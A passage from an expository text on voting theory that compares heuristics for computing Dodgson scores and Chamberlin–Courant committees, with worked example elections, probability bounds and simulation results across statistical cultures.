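### The Chamberlin–Courant experiment

*Drawing a Map of Elections* compares adding with removing for a different voting rule, Chamberlin–Courant, which elects a committee of fixed size. Each voter's representative is the committee member they rank highest. A voter adds 0 to the committee's dissatisfaction score if that member is their first choice, 1 if it is their second, and so on. The committee with the lowest total wins, and finding it is NP-hard.

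The sequential method starts with an empty committee and adds whichever candidate lowers the total most. The removal method starts with all the candidates and drops whichever one raises it least. A two-voter example shows why removal can do better:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, z, w, y |
| 2 | y, z, w, x |

For a committee of two, the sequential method first picks z, everyone's second choice, for a total of 2. Adding x or y lowers the total only to 1. The removal method drops z and w without raising the total from 0, leaving x and y. As in the three-ballot Dodgson election, an early choice that looked good prevents the best result.

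The experiment used the same 480 elections as the solver timings, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters. It divided each method's dissatisfaction score by the optimal one and left out elections where the optimum was 0. These are some of the average ratios:

| Statistical culture | Sequential | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Urn | 2.375 | 1.192 |
| Points on a sphere | 1.265 | 1.148 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh's model) | 1.084 | 1.028 |
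| Impartial culture | 1.142 | 1.17 |
| 10-dimensional cube | 1.048 | 1.101 |
| 20-dimensional cube | 1.052 | 1.084 |
| Mallows | 1.037 | 1.053 |

In the sphere and cube models, voters and candidates are random points, and voters prefer candidates closer to them. In the Mallows model, ballots are random variations on one central ranking. *Map of Elections* (Szufa, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which removal found the better committee in most of the elections where the results differed. It did so even though the sequential method has stronger theoretical guarantees when the score measures satisfaction instead of dissatisfaction.

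The large ratio for urn elections can correspond to a small difference in satisfaction. These elections contain groups of identical voters, so a good committee can give most voters their first choice, and the optimal dissatisfaction is often low. If it were 40, a ratio of 2.375 would mean a dissatisfaction of 95. Out of a maximum of 9,900 points, the two committees would then have satisfaction scores of 9,860 and 9,805, a difference of less than 1%.

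None of these ratios can be used as an estimate for Dodgson scores. Any set of candidates of the right size is a valid committee, so the number of steps is fixed in advance for both methods, and a poor choice only makes voters less satisfied. Removal greedy for Dodgson has to stop when the next move would deprive a* of a majority, and an early mistake can leave it with many pushes that it cannot shorten. Every committee seat also counts the same, whereas filler candidates can make one extra vote for a* take a single swap on one ballot and a hundred on another.

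## When is it enough to count the missing votes?

The quickest estimate of the Dodgson score ignores filler candidates. It adds up a*'s deficits, as if a* could overtake any rival on any ballot with a single swap. In the three-ballot election, a* needs two more votes against b and one against c, so the deficit count is 3.

The Dodgson score is never lower than this count, because each swap reduces at most one deficit by one. Here the score is 8, because a* also has to pass five fillers.

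The deficit count is also the score under a rule that counts reversed head-to-head preferences instead of swaps. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* calls this rule Simplified Dodgson.

### When the count is exact

Suppose a* has a deficit of 5 against r, and r is directly above a* on at least five ballots. Then a* can gain the missing votes with five swaps. If every live rival is directly above a* on enough ballots, the deficit count is the Dodgson score. Only one candidate can be directly above a* on each ballot, so the swaps for different rivals use different ballots. Swapping a* with one rival also leaves its votes against the other candidates unchanged.

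The same condition has a second form that is often easier to use. A ballot is blocked for r if r is above a* with at least one other candidate between them. If a* overtakes r wherever the two are neighbours, r stays ahead only on the blocked ballots, so there are enough direct swaps exactly when fewer than half of all ballots are blocked for r. In the three-ballot election, all three ballots are blocked for b and two are blocked for c, so the condition fails for both.

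The count can still be exact when the condition fails. Homan and Hemaspaandra give an example with 100 voters in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*:

| Voters | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 20 | d, c, b, a |
| 20 | a, d, c, b |
| 20 | b, a, d, c |
| 20 | c, d, a, b |
| 20 | c, b, a, d |

Candidate a has a deficit of 11 against b and 11 against c. No ballot places c directly above a, but a can pass b and then c on 11 of the ballots in the first row. That takes 22 swaps, each of which gains a needed vote.

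On single-crossing ballots, the deficit count can be too low for some candidates, as in the earlier example with a count of 5 and a score of 6. But Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that it is always exact for the Dodgson winner. With an odd number of voters, the winner beats everyone, so the count and the score are both 0. With an even number, the winner beats or ties everyone, and moving that candidate to the top of the two middle ballots breaks all the ties. Each swap this requires breaks one tie, so the number of swaps equals the count.

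Sequential greedy also finds the exact score whenever every live rival has enough direct ballots. Every push takes at least one swap per live rival overtaken, and in this case a push that takes exactly one per rival is available until a* wins. In the 100-voter election, where c has no direct ballots, greedy's answer depends on how it breaks ties. It returns 22 if it always chooses the longest of the tied pushes. If it first moves a* past b on eleven ballots from the third row, it then needs two swaps for each vote against c and returns 33.

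### How far the count can fall short

Each missing vote takes at most m − 1 swaps, since no push is longer than that. The Dodgson score is therefore at most m − 1 times the deficit count. The following election with seven voters and six candidates comes close to this limit:

| Ballot | Order, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 1 | r, f1, f2, f3, a*, f4 |
| 2 | r, f1, f2, f4, a*, f3 |
| 3 | r, f1, f3, f4, a*, f2 |
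| 4 | r, f2, f3, f4, a*, f1 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | a*, then everyone else |

Candidate a* beats each filler by four votes to three but loses to r by the same margin, so the count of missing votes is 1. The Dodgson score is 4, because moving a* above r takes four swaps on any one of the first four ballots.

With 100 fillers and 199 voters, the same design gives a count of 1 and a score of 100. In general, the score is (m − 2) times the count. The design cannot place every filler between r and a* on all the ballots where r leads, because the fillers would then beat a* too, and a* would also need to gain votes against them.

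### Three versions of the count

All three published versions start from the margin of each rival r, which is the number of voters who rank r above a* minus the number who rank a* above r.

- **Tideman's score** is the sum of all the positive margins.
- **Dodgson Quick** halves each positive margin, rounds it up to a whole number and adds up the results.
- **GreedyScore** adds ⌊margin/2⌋ + 1 for each rival whose margin is zero or more. It then adds 1 for each rival whose margin is at least twice the number of ballots that place the rival directly above a*.

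Tideman suggested the first in 1987 as a substitute for Dodgson's rule. According to McCabe-Dansted, Tideman expected the two to agree when the serious contenders "appeared in enough rankings just below the candidates that beat them", but did not investigate how often that happens. *Approximability of Dodgson's Rule* (McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko, 2006) introduced Dodgson Quick. Homan and Hemaspaandra independently introduced GreedyScore at about the same time.

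| Score | a* in the three-ballot election | a in the 100-voter election |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman's score | 3 + 1 = 4 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Dodgson Quick | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| GreedyScore | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 11 + 11 + 1 = 23 |
| Dodgson score | 8 | 22 |

Dodgson Quick is the deficit count for the definition that requires only a tie. Under that definition, the score in the 100-voter election is 20. With an odd number of voters, Dodgson Quick is also the deficit count under the usual definition. GreedyScore is the usual deficit count plus a penalty of 1 for each rival with too few direct ballots. In the first election, the penalties raise the count from 3 to 5, which is still below the true score of 8. In the second, the penalty raises a correct count of 22 to 23.

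Tideman's score and Dodgson Quick require only the margins, while GreedyScore also depends on which candidates are adjacent in the voters' rankings. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues consider it an advantage that Dodgson Quick needs only the margins, because this makes the rule easier to study and to compare with other simple rules. But the margins alone are not enough to tell whether the count is exact.

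### "Definitely" or "maybe"

GreedyScore returns a score and a label, which is "definitely" if every live rival has enough direct ballots and "maybe" otherwise. GreedyWinner runs GreedyScore on all the candidates and checks whether a given candidate has the lowest score. Its label is "definitely" only if all the scores have that label.

Homan and Hemaspaandra call an algorithm self-knowingly correct if every answer it labels "definitely" is right. They allow answers labeled "maybe" to be wrong, and describe GreedyScore's number in those cases as "a half-hearted stab at the score". An algorithm that labeled every answer "maybe" would also meet the definition, so the property is useful only with a proof that "definitely" is common.

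For many hard problems, such a label is easy to add. A program that looks for a solution to a set of equations can substitute its answer into them and report success only if they hold. A Dodgson score is harder to check, because a list of swaps proves only that the score is no higher than some number. GreedyScore can guarantee its answer in the "definitely" cases because the deficit count proves that the score is no lower.

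Homan and Hemaspaandra contrast this with heuristics that are right on most inputs but give no sign of when they are wrong. Their idea also differs from a fast average running time, which concerns how long an algorithm takes rather than how often it succeeds. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) shows that any problem with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on average over uniformly random inputs also has a fast self-knowingly correct algorithm whose share of "maybe" answers shrinks to zero. The reverse does not always hold.

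GreedyWinner is more cautious than it needs to be. In the three-ballot election, b beats every other candidate, and GreedyScore returns 0 and "definitely" for b. But it returns "maybe" for a*, so GreedyWinner also returns "maybe" when asked whether b wins. a*'s deficit count is 3, so its score must be above 0, and b wins whatever the exact score is.

### Why the count suits large random electorates

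Under impartial culture, a given rival r stands directly above a* on about n/m of the n ballots. If r and a* are treated as a single block, the block and the other m − 2 candidates can appear in (m − 1)! orders, which is 1/m of the m! possible rankings.

The number of votes a* needs grows more slowly. The number of voters who prefer r is about n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so a* typically needs roughly √n/2 votes to overtake a live rival. With 5 candidates and 85 voters, r is directly above a* on about 17 ballots, and a* typically needs about 5 of them. With 25 candidates and 25 voters, there is about one such ballot, and a* typically needs two or three votes.

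Homan and Hemaspaandra turned this comparison into a theorem. In a random election with m candidates and n voters, the probability that GreedyWinner returns "maybe" for any candidate is less than

2(m² − m) · e^(−n/(8m²)).

The proof allows each of the two quantities to miss its average by n/(4m) ballots. If at most n/2 + n/(4m) voters prefer r, a* needs at most about n/(4m) more votes. If r is directly above a* on at least n/m − n/(4m) = 3n/(4m) ballots, there are enough direct swaps to gain those votes. By Chernoff's inequality for sums of independent variables, a count over n voters misses its average by more than t in a given direction with probability below e^(−2t²/n). Setting t = n/(4m) gives e^(−n/(8m²)) for each quantity. Adding these probabilities over both quantities and all m² − m ordered pairs of candidates gives the bound.

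Counting blocked ballots gives a much better bound from the same inequality, with an exponent 16 times as large. A ballot is blocked for r with probability 1/2 − 1/m, and GreedyScore has enough direct swaps unless at least half of the ballots are blocked. That would be at least n/m more blocked ballots than average, which happens for each pair with probability at most e^(−2n/m²). The probability that it happens for any pair is therefore at most (m² − m) · e^(−2n/m²). The table shows how many voters each bound requires before it guarantees "definitely" for every candidate in at least 99% of random elections.

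| Candidates | Homan and Hemaspaandra's bound | Blocked-ballot bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,659 voters | 96 voters |
| 10 | 7,839 voters | 456 voters |
| 25 | 58,477 voters | 3,439 voters |

For small elections, it is better to calculate the probabilities directly. With 5 candidates and 85 voters, the chance that at least half of the ballots are blocked for a given rival is about 0.006%. Summing over all 20 ordered pairs shows that GreedyWinner returns "maybe" in at most about 0.11% of elections. The original bound is above 1 here, so it is uninformative. With 25 candidates and 25 voters, that chance is about a third for each rival, so the condition fails for about eight of a candidate's 24 rivals on average.

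McCabe-Dansted and colleagues proved a similar result for Dodgson Quick. For a fixed number of candidates, the probability that it gives a candidate the wrong score is at most 2m · e^(−βn), where β is a positive constant that depends on m. They don't give a value for β, but McCabe-Dansted also gives an explicit bound of m³/n. That bound uses only the variance of the counts and is much weaker. With five candidates, it requires 12,500 voters to bring the probability of a wrong score for one candidate below 1%.

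Homan and Hemaspaandra's theorem also covers a growing number of candidates. The chance of a "maybe" still goes to zero if n grows faster than m² by a factor of some fixed positive power of m, for example if n = m³.

McCabe-Dansted and colleagues use the fast convergence to build an exact algorithm. It takes the number of voters with each ranking, computes the Dodgson Quick score, and checks whether there are enough direct ballots. It turns to integer programming only if the check fails. This slower step becomes rare so quickly as the number of voters grows that, for a fixed number of candidates, the algorithm's average running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters.

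These theorems do not require votes to be perfectly random. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Xia and Zheng (2022) let an adversary choose a ranking for each voter. Each voter casts that ranking with probability 1 − α and otherwise votes at random. The paper proves that the Dodgson score remains easy to compute with high probability if α is close enough to 1, while the score under Kemeny's rule, another voting rule based on swaps, is hard to compute.

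The share of blocked ballots roughly indicates how much influence the adversary can have. Even if the adversary chooses only rankings that are blocked for r, the average share stays below half as long as 1 − α is less than 2/(m + 2). This limit is about 29% with 5 candidates and 7% with 25. Below it, the deficit count is still exact for nearly all elections once there are enough voters. Xia and Zheng also proved hardness for models where the adversary controls the top of each ballot and only the lower places are random, because a hard election can then fit entirely into the top places.

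### Odd electorates and Tideman's score

Under impartial culture, the probability that Tideman's rule picks the Dodgson winner also approaches 1, but more slowly than for Dodgson Quick. This difference comes from rounding, which matters only when the number of voters is odd.

With an even number of voters, every margin is even and can be halved without rounding. Every candidate's Dodgson Quick score is therefore half their Tideman score, and the two rules elect the same candidate. With an odd number of voters, every margin is odd, and rounding adds one half for each rival who beats the candidate. The Dodgson Quick score is then half the sum of the candidate's Tideman score and number of defeats.

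Tideman's rule therefore treats several narrow defeats too leniently. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues give an example with five candidates, of whom these two have the lowest scores:

| Candidate | Defeats | Tideman's score | Dodgson Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Four, by 1 vote each | 4 | 4 |
| y | One, by 5 votes | 5 | 3 |

Candidate x needs one more vote against each of four rivals, while y needs only three more votes in all. Tideman's rule elects x and Dodgson Quick elects y. Five is the smallest number of candidates for which the two rules can have different sole winners.

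The same example shows why the probability of error cannot shrink exponentially. Suppose the first few voters form this election, which has a small but constant probability. An even number of voters remains. If each ranking occurs among them as often as its reverse, they leave every margin unchanged. There are m!/2 pairs of opposite rankings, and each pair balances with probability of order 1/√n, so all of them balance with probability of order n^(−m!/4). For five candidates that is n⁻³⁰, which is tiny but eventually larger than any exponentially shrinking quantity.

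The actual error is far larger than this lower limit. Rounding can change the winner only if the leading candidates' Tideman scores differ by no more than m. The typical difference grows like √n, so the chance of a wrong winner should fall roughly like 1/√n. In McCabe-Dansted and colleagues' simulations with five candidates, the error rate did halve when the number of voters rose about fourfold, from 257 to 1,025.

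### Bounds from both sides

The earlier methods give several lower bounds on the Dodgson score, and only half of Tideman's score is weaker than the deficit count. McCabe-Dansted orders them from weakest to strongest: half of Tideman's score, Dodgson Quick (the deficit count), the relaxed minimum, the relaxed minimum rounded up, and the Dodgson score itself. Sequential greedy and the LP-based estimate are never below the Dodgson score, so they come last. The second column of figures is for the earlier election with three live rivals, u, v and w, and one filler on each ballot.

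| Quantity | Three-ballot election | Election with u, v and w |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Tideman's score | 2 | 1.5 |
| Deficit count | 3 | 3 |
| Relaxed minimum | 8 | 4.5 |
| Dodgson score | 8 | 5 |
| Sequential greedy | 9 | 5 |
| LP-based estimate | 23.4 | 11.0 |

The relaxation improves so much on the deficit count because it includes the swaps needed to pass fillers. In the second election, the relaxed minimum of 4.5 rounds up to 5, which matches the greedy result and proves that the score is 5 without an integer program. In the first, the marginal-cost version of greedy returns 8, which equals the relaxed minimum, so the score is 8.

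The bounds can also identify a winner without giving any other candidate's exact score. If a candidate's greedy answer is lower than every other candidate's deficit count, that candidate must be the sole Dodgson winner. In the three-ballot election, greedy returns 0 for b and every other candidate has a deficit count of at least 1, so this test proves that b wins, although GreedyWinner returns only "maybe".

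## In which elections do the heuristics do well or badly?

To learn what errors to expect from a heuristic on ordinary ballots, we have to run it and an exact method on the same elections and compare their answers, because worst-case guarantees are of little use for predicting those errors.

### How to measure the error

For each candidate, we compute the exact score with an integer program and divide the heuristic's score by it. A useful report includes the mean ratio, the worst ratio and the share of exact answers. Readers also need to know whether the results cover every candidate or only the winner, and how the heuristic breaks ties, because both choices can change the results a lot.

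In the earlier election with 100 voters, 20 voters submit each of the rankings dcba, adcb, badc, cdab and cbad. Sequential greedy has many ties to break in this election because several pushes take exactly one swap per live rival.

| Candidate | Dodgson score | Greedy, always taking the longest tied push | Greedy, with the worst tied choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| b | 42 | 42 | 53 |
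| c | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| d | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With the worst choices, the ratios are 1.5, 1.26, 1 and 1. The mean ratio in an experiment would be 1.19 if every candidate were scored, but 1 if only the winners, c and d, were scored. If ties go to the longest push, every ratio is 1.

The ratio is undefined for Condorcet winners because their score is 0. In the 2025 dataset from *Drawing a Map of Elections*, 264 of the 480 elections had a Condorcet winner, so an experiment that scored only winners would lose 55% of its data. Scoring all 100 candidates in each election would lose only 264 of 48,000 ratios, but most of the remaining ratios would belong to candidates with no chance of winning.

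The excluded elections are not a random sample. Almost all the single-crossing elections in the dataset had a Condorcet winner, but only one of the 20 impartial-culture elections did. The number of voters also matters. Single-peaked and group-separable elections always have a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd, but the dataset used 100 voters, and ties left about half the elections in some of these groups without one. With 101 voters, a winners-only comparison would have excluded every single-peaked and group-separable election.

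We can estimate in advance how much data will remain. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) studies electorates that grow without limit and adds up each candidate's probability of being the Condorcet winner, since at most one can be. With three candidates under impartial culture, a candidate's margins against the two rivals have a correlation of 1/3, so the chance that both are positive tends to 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Multiplying by three gives 0.912, so only about 9% of such elections would have a winner with a positive score. Real data may leave even less, since *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* describes Condorcet winners as extremely frequent in real-world datasets.

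The ratio of scores is easy to confuse with the share of elections in which a heuristic picks the Dodgson winner. That share can be high even if the scores are poor, because any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner agrees with Dodgson's rule whenever there is one. If such a rule agreed with Dodgson's in 90% of the 480 elections, all 48 errors would fall among the 216 elections without a Condorcet winner, an error rate of 22% in those elections.

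### The published figures

Most published measurements are of winners. No one appears to have published the ratio of sequential greedy's score to the exact score for different statistical cultures. Covey provides a worst-case guarantee. Recknagel and Besold timed exact searches and described their program as a first step towards testing approximation algorithms. *Drawing a Map of Elections* reports only solver times for Dodgson's rule and gives approximation ratios only for committees. The dataset and solver already exist, so measuring the ratio for sequential greedy would require only a greedy program and some computing time.

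The most detailed winner figures come from McCabe-Dansted's 2006 thesis. It compares three simple rules with Dodgson's rule under impartial culture, and breaks ties by the first voter's ballot. Two of them are Dodgson Quick, which is the deficit count for these odd electorates, and Tideman's rule, which adds up the margins of defeat. The third, Simpson's rule, looks only at each candidate's heaviest defeat and elects the candidate for whom it is smallest. With five candidates, the rules missed the Dodgson winner in these shares of elections:

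| Voters | Dodgson Quick | Tideman | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 5.76% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 0.23% | 6.57% |
| 9 | 0.055% | 0.395% | 5.78% |
| 15 | 0.005% | 0.605% | 4.83% |
| 25 | 0% | 0.795% | 4.19% |
| 85 | 0% | 0.82% | 3.02% |
| 257 | 0% | 0.59% | 2.34% |
| 1,025 | 0% | 0.295% | 2.16% |

The thesis reports 10,000 simulations per figure, but a rate of 0.005% would require at least 20,000. With either number of simulations, a rate of zero means that errors are rare, but they may still occur.

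Breaking ties hides some errors, since two rules can produce different sets of tied winners and still elect the same candidate. When McCabe-Dansted compared the full sets of tied winners for three voters, the miss rate of both Dodgson Quick and Tideman's rule rose from 0.15% to 0.43%. Tideman's rate peaked at 1.6%, with 33 voters.

As the number of voters grows, the rate at which Simpson's rule misses the Dodgson winner levels off above zero. In a separate simulation of the large-electorate limit, it missed the winner in 1.7% of elections with five candidates and 5.0% with eight. Simpson's rule counts only a candidate's worst defeat, but several moderate defeats can add up to a high Dodgson score.

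Adding candidates makes the task harder. The next table shows how often Dodgson Quick picked the Dodgson winner:

| Candidates | 3 voters | 7 voters | 25 voters | 85 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.95% | 100% |
| 9 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 15 | 94.7% | 93.4% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 90.0% | 86.6% | 92.7% | 98.4% |

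With 25 candidates and 85 voters, Tideman's rule was right in 95.3% of elections and Simpson's in 79.6%. Both figures assume that voters choose their rankings independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Other kinds of election can give very different results.

### A comparison by type of election

| Type of election | Deficit count | Sequential greedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates | Always exact | Exact if ties go to the longest push | Proof |
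| Independent voters who far outnumber candidates | Nearly always exact | Nearly always exact | Proof; simulations of winners |
| Independent voters, many candidates | Often too low, but usually picks the winner | Typical error unknown | Simulations of winners |
| Large electorate, one especially popular ranking | Exact for every candidate | Exact if ties go to the longest push | Inference from averages |
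| Large electorate, several popular rankings | Can elect the wrong candidate | Can be too high | Proof for the count; inference for greedy |
| Single-peaked ballots | Always exact | Exact if ties go to the longest push | Proof |
| Single-crossing or group-separable ballots | Can be too low for losing candidates | Can be too high | Counterexample |
| Elections built from set cover | Can be far too low | Can be close to its worst case | Proof |

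### Many voters and few candidates

The figures in the row for three candidates are all 100% because the deficit count is then exact in every election. Suppose a* trails only one rival. Only the third candidate can be a filler, and a* already beats that candidate. The filler therefore ranks above a* on fewer than half of the ballots, so fewer than half are blocked, which is few enough for the count to be exact.

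If a* trails both rivals, there are no fillers at the start. We can push a* past both rivals on the same ballots until the smaller deficit reaches zero. We can then get the votes still missing against the other rival from ballots where only that rival is above a*. There are always enough such ballots, because the number of missing votes equals the number of these ballots minus the number where only the rival with the smaller deficit is above a*. Sequential greedy makes the same pushes if it breaks ties in favour of the longest push.

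With more candidates, we can use the theorems for impartial culture to bound greedy's average ratio to the Dodgson score. For 5 candidates and 85 voters, every candidate has enough direct ballots for greedy to be exact in all but 0.11% of elections. In the rest, greedy returns at most H₄ ≈ 2.08 times the Dodgson score, so the mean ratio is at most 1 + 0.0011 × 1.08, or about 1.001. For 10 candidates and 456 voters, at most 1% of elections have a candidate without enough direct ballots, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.02.

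These limits come from a proof, not a simulation, so the true averages are probably lower. They apply to any tie-breaking rule.

### Few voters and many candidates

When candidates outnumber voters, a* usually cannot gain a vote against a given rival with a single swap. With 25 candidates and 7 voters, a given rival is directly above a* on only 0.28 ballots on average, but a* needs at least one more vote against every rival it does not already beat. Gaining most of these votes therefore means moving a* past other candidates too. Some of them are candidates a* already beats, and the deficit count leaves out the swaps needed to pass them.

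Dodgson Quick still found the winner in 86.6% of these elections, partly because some of them have a Condorcet winner. Another likely reason is that fillers raise the scores of all the leading candidates, which often leaves their order unchanged. The count can therefore be a fair guide to the winner even when it estimates the score poorly.

Its success rate was lowest at around seven voters, with rates of 87.2%, 86.6% and 87.3% for five, seven and nine voters. Each figure comes from 10,000 simulations and has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the exact low point is uncertain. The rate clearly recovers in larger electorates, because direct ballots increase faster than typical deficits.

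A small electorate limits sequential greedy's error, because with n voters its answer is at most n times the Dodgson score, however many candidates there are. Suppose the remaining deficits add up to R votes. The pushes in an optimal solution can still supply all R, so at least one of them takes at most score/R places per vote. Greedy's next push takes no more places per vote than that one and supplies at most R needed votes, so its length is at most the score. The final answer is the sum of one push length per ballot, so it is at most n times the score.

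With three voters, the ratio is therefore at most 3, even with 1,000 candidates, for which the general guarantee is 7.48. This is only an upper limit, and the most obvious experiment would be to measure the typical ratio for such elections.

### One popular ranking

Real voters are not independent, and correlation between them can help or harm the heuristics. It is harmless in the Perturbed Culture model, which *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* uses to study strategic voting. In this model, each voter adopts the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. For any θ above 0, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to 1 as the electorate grows. When one exists, every heuristic that elects Condorcet winners finds the Dodgson winner.

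The other candidates' scores are also easy to find. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, five candidates and θ = 0.4. The candidate ranked third in the reference ranking loses to each of the top two by about 700 votes to 300, so both deficits are about 201. About 405 ballots match the reference ranking exactly. Moving the candidate to the top of 201 of them takes 402 swaps, and every swap gains a needed vote.

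In a real sample, the two deficits would differ slightly by chance. The random ballots can make up the difference, because many of them place the remaining rival directly above the candidate. The same argument applies to any position in the reference ranking, so the deficit count should be exact for every candidate with probability tending to 1. Sequential greedy finds the same swaps if it breaks ties in favor of the longest push.

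GreedyScore would nevertheless return "maybe" in this example. The top candidate is above the third with someone in between on about 58% of the ballots, so the check for direct ballots fails. GreedyScore would also add a penalty of 1 and return a score of 403 instead of 402.

### Several popular rankings

The heuristics start to fail when several conflicting rankings are popular. Impartial anonymous culture produces such elections because it makes every possible set of vote counts for the rankings equally likely. With two candidates and a billion voters, a 90–10 split is as likely as an even one, whereas impartial culture gives each candidate almost exactly half of the votes.

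This is a special case of the urn model. We put one ball for each ranking into an urn, draw a ball for each voter, and return it with another of the same kind. Early draws influence all the later ones, so the shares of the rankings can settle at almost any values.

McCabe-Dansted proved in 2010 that with four or more candidates, the winners under Dodgson Quick, Tideman's rule and GreedyWinner do not converge to the Dodgson winner under this culture. The chance of a wrong winner stays above some positive number, however many people vote. The proof starts from an election with these proportions:

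| Voters out of every 78 | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 32 | a, b, c, x |
| 24 | c, x, a, b |
| 20 | b, c, x, a |
| 2 | c, b, a, x |

The proof uses the definition of the Dodgson score in which a candidate only has to tie each rival. Candidate a needs seven more votes against c and five more against x, so its deficit count is 12. But c is never directly above a, so each of the seven votes against c takes at least two swaps. The Dodgson score of a is therefore 14.

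Candidate c needs 13 more votes against b, who is directly above c on 52 ballots, so c's deficit count and Dodgson score are both 13. The other two candidates have higher scores. Dodgson Quick elects a, with a score of 12, but the Dodgson winner is c.

The error persists when the whole electorate is copied, since all the scores grow in proportion, and it also survives small changes to the ballots. Changing one ballot alters any candidate's deficit count or Dodgson score by at most m − 1 = 3, so it reduces the winner's lead by at most 6. The winner leads by at least one swap per 78 voters under both rules, so both winners stay the same if fewer than one voter in 468 votes differently. Dodgson Quick is therefore wrong throughout a region of ballot proportions around the example. In a large electorate, impartial anonymous culture gives every such region a fixed, positive probability.

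The proof does not show that these errors are common. An election falls in this region only if fewer than one vote in 468 goes to the 20 rankings missing from the table. The probability of that is at most 1,771/468²⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁰. The true error rate is higher because other regions have the same fault, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of it.

Under this culture, Dodgson Quick also loses its advantage over Tideman's rule. McCabe-Dansted shows that the two rules converge to each other, electing different winners in at most about 1.1% of elections with four candidates and 100,000 voters. Rounding the margins matters less as they grow, but both rules still ignore fillers.

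The relaxed rules converge to Dodgson's rule as the electorate grows, because their error is bounded for a given number of candidates and the leading scores rarely differ by less than that bound. To prove that such close scores are rare, McCabe-Dansted groups elections that differ only in how many voters submit a certain ranking and how many submit its reverse. Moving one voter from the reverse to the ranking increases the score gap between the ranking's top and bottom candidates by at least one point. Each possible gap therefore occurs at most once in a group, and the groups grow with the electorate, so small gaps make up a shrinking share of each group. With four candidates and 1.3 million voters, the relaxed and exact winners differ in at most about 1% of elections.

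The theorem about GreedyWinner does not apply to sequential greedy, which adds up real swaps. In the election above, sequential greedy returns 13 for c and at least 14 for a, so it elects the right candidate. But its scores can also stay wrong as the electorate grows. Recall this example, in which a* already beats the fillers f1 to f4:

| Share of voters | Order, from the top down to a* |
|---|---|
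| One third | b, a* |
| One third | c, b, f1, a* |
| One third | c, f2, f3, f4, a* |

In a large electorate, a* needs to gain about n/6 votes against each of b and c. Moving a* to the top of n/6 ballots in the second group gains the votes against both and takes n/2 swaps. The greedy heuristic first moves a* past b on n/6 ballots in the first group, because each takes only one swap. It then moves a* past c on n/6 ballots in the second group, which takes another n/2 swaps. The total is n/6 + n/2 = 2n/3 swaps, a third more than necessary.

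Small changes in the proportions would not alter the order of the greedy algorithm's choices, so under impartial anonymous culture an error close to one third has a tiny but positive chance of occurring in an electorate of any size. This inference is about scores, and whether the algorithm's choice of winner converges under this culture seems to be an open question.

### Ballots with a shared structure

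The deficit count is exact for every candidate when ballots are single-peaked. Sequential greedy is also safe on these ballots, but only with the right tie-breaking rule. In the earlier example with 101 voters, candidate p has a score of 70 and needs 10 votes against a2, 20 against a3 and 40 against a4. Suppose every ballot lists the candidates above p in numerical order, so that a4 is directly above p on every ballot that ranks a4 above p.

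If greedy always takes the longest tied push, it proceeds as follows:

| Rivals passed | Pushes | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| a2, a3 and a4 | 10 | 30 |
| a3 and a4 | 10 | 20 |
| a4 | 20 | 20 |

The total is 70, which is the exact score. But greedy could instead start by passing a4 alone on 40 of the 50 ballots where a2, a3 and a4 are all ahead, since this also takes one swap per live rival. Candidate a4 then becomes a filler. Greedy next uses three swaps on each of the remaining ten of those 50 ballots to pass a2 and a3, and two swaps on each of ten other ballots to pass a3. It returns 40 + 30 + 20 = 90, which is 1.29 times the exact score.

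The longest-push rule finds the minimum number of swaps whenever all ballots are single-peaked. On each side of p, rivals closer to p have deficits at least as large as those farther away. Greedy can therefore move p past all the live rivals on that side together until the farthest one's deficit reaches zero. The number of votes p still needs against the next rival then equals the number of ballots on which that rival is above p and the farther one is not. Greedy has not yet used any of these ballots, and they contain no fillers above p. It can repeat this step until p wins, without wasting any swaps.

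Other structures give weaker results. Ballots are group-separable if we can split every set of two or more candidates into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. The caterpillar elections that took the solver so long are group-separable. With an odd number of voters, these elections have a Condorcet winner, so the heuristics find the winner at once, but they can still misjudge the other candidates.

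The deficit count and greedy can both miss the Dodgson score on group-separable ballots. In an example from Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, two ballots rank a, b, p, c and two rank a, c, p, b. They use it for single-crossing ballots, but it is also group-separable, because a is always first, b is always above or below both p and c, and p and c can then be separated from each other. The deficit count for p is 5, but the score is 6. Greedy returns 6 if it breaks ties in favor of the longest push, but can return 7 if it first moves p past b and c in separate pushes.

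*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) still lists as open questions how hard it is to compute scores on single-crossing ballots and whether winners are easy to find when the candidates lie on a tree instead of a line and the number of voters is even. An odd number of voters avoids the difficulty on trees too, so experiments on structured ballots should include elections with an even number.

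### Elections built from set cover

The heuristics differ most on the elections from the hardness proofs. In the seven-ballot example with 120 fillers, the deficit count is 4 and the true score is 44.

Greedy starts with three tied choices, each of which passes two live rivals with 22 swaps. If it begins with the first or third ballot, it finds the exact score. If it begins with the second, it passes u2 and u3 and then needs separate pushes of 22 and 21 places for u1 and u4, for a total of 65 swaps, or 1.48 times the exact score. Breaking the tie by taking the longest push does not help, since all three are equally long.

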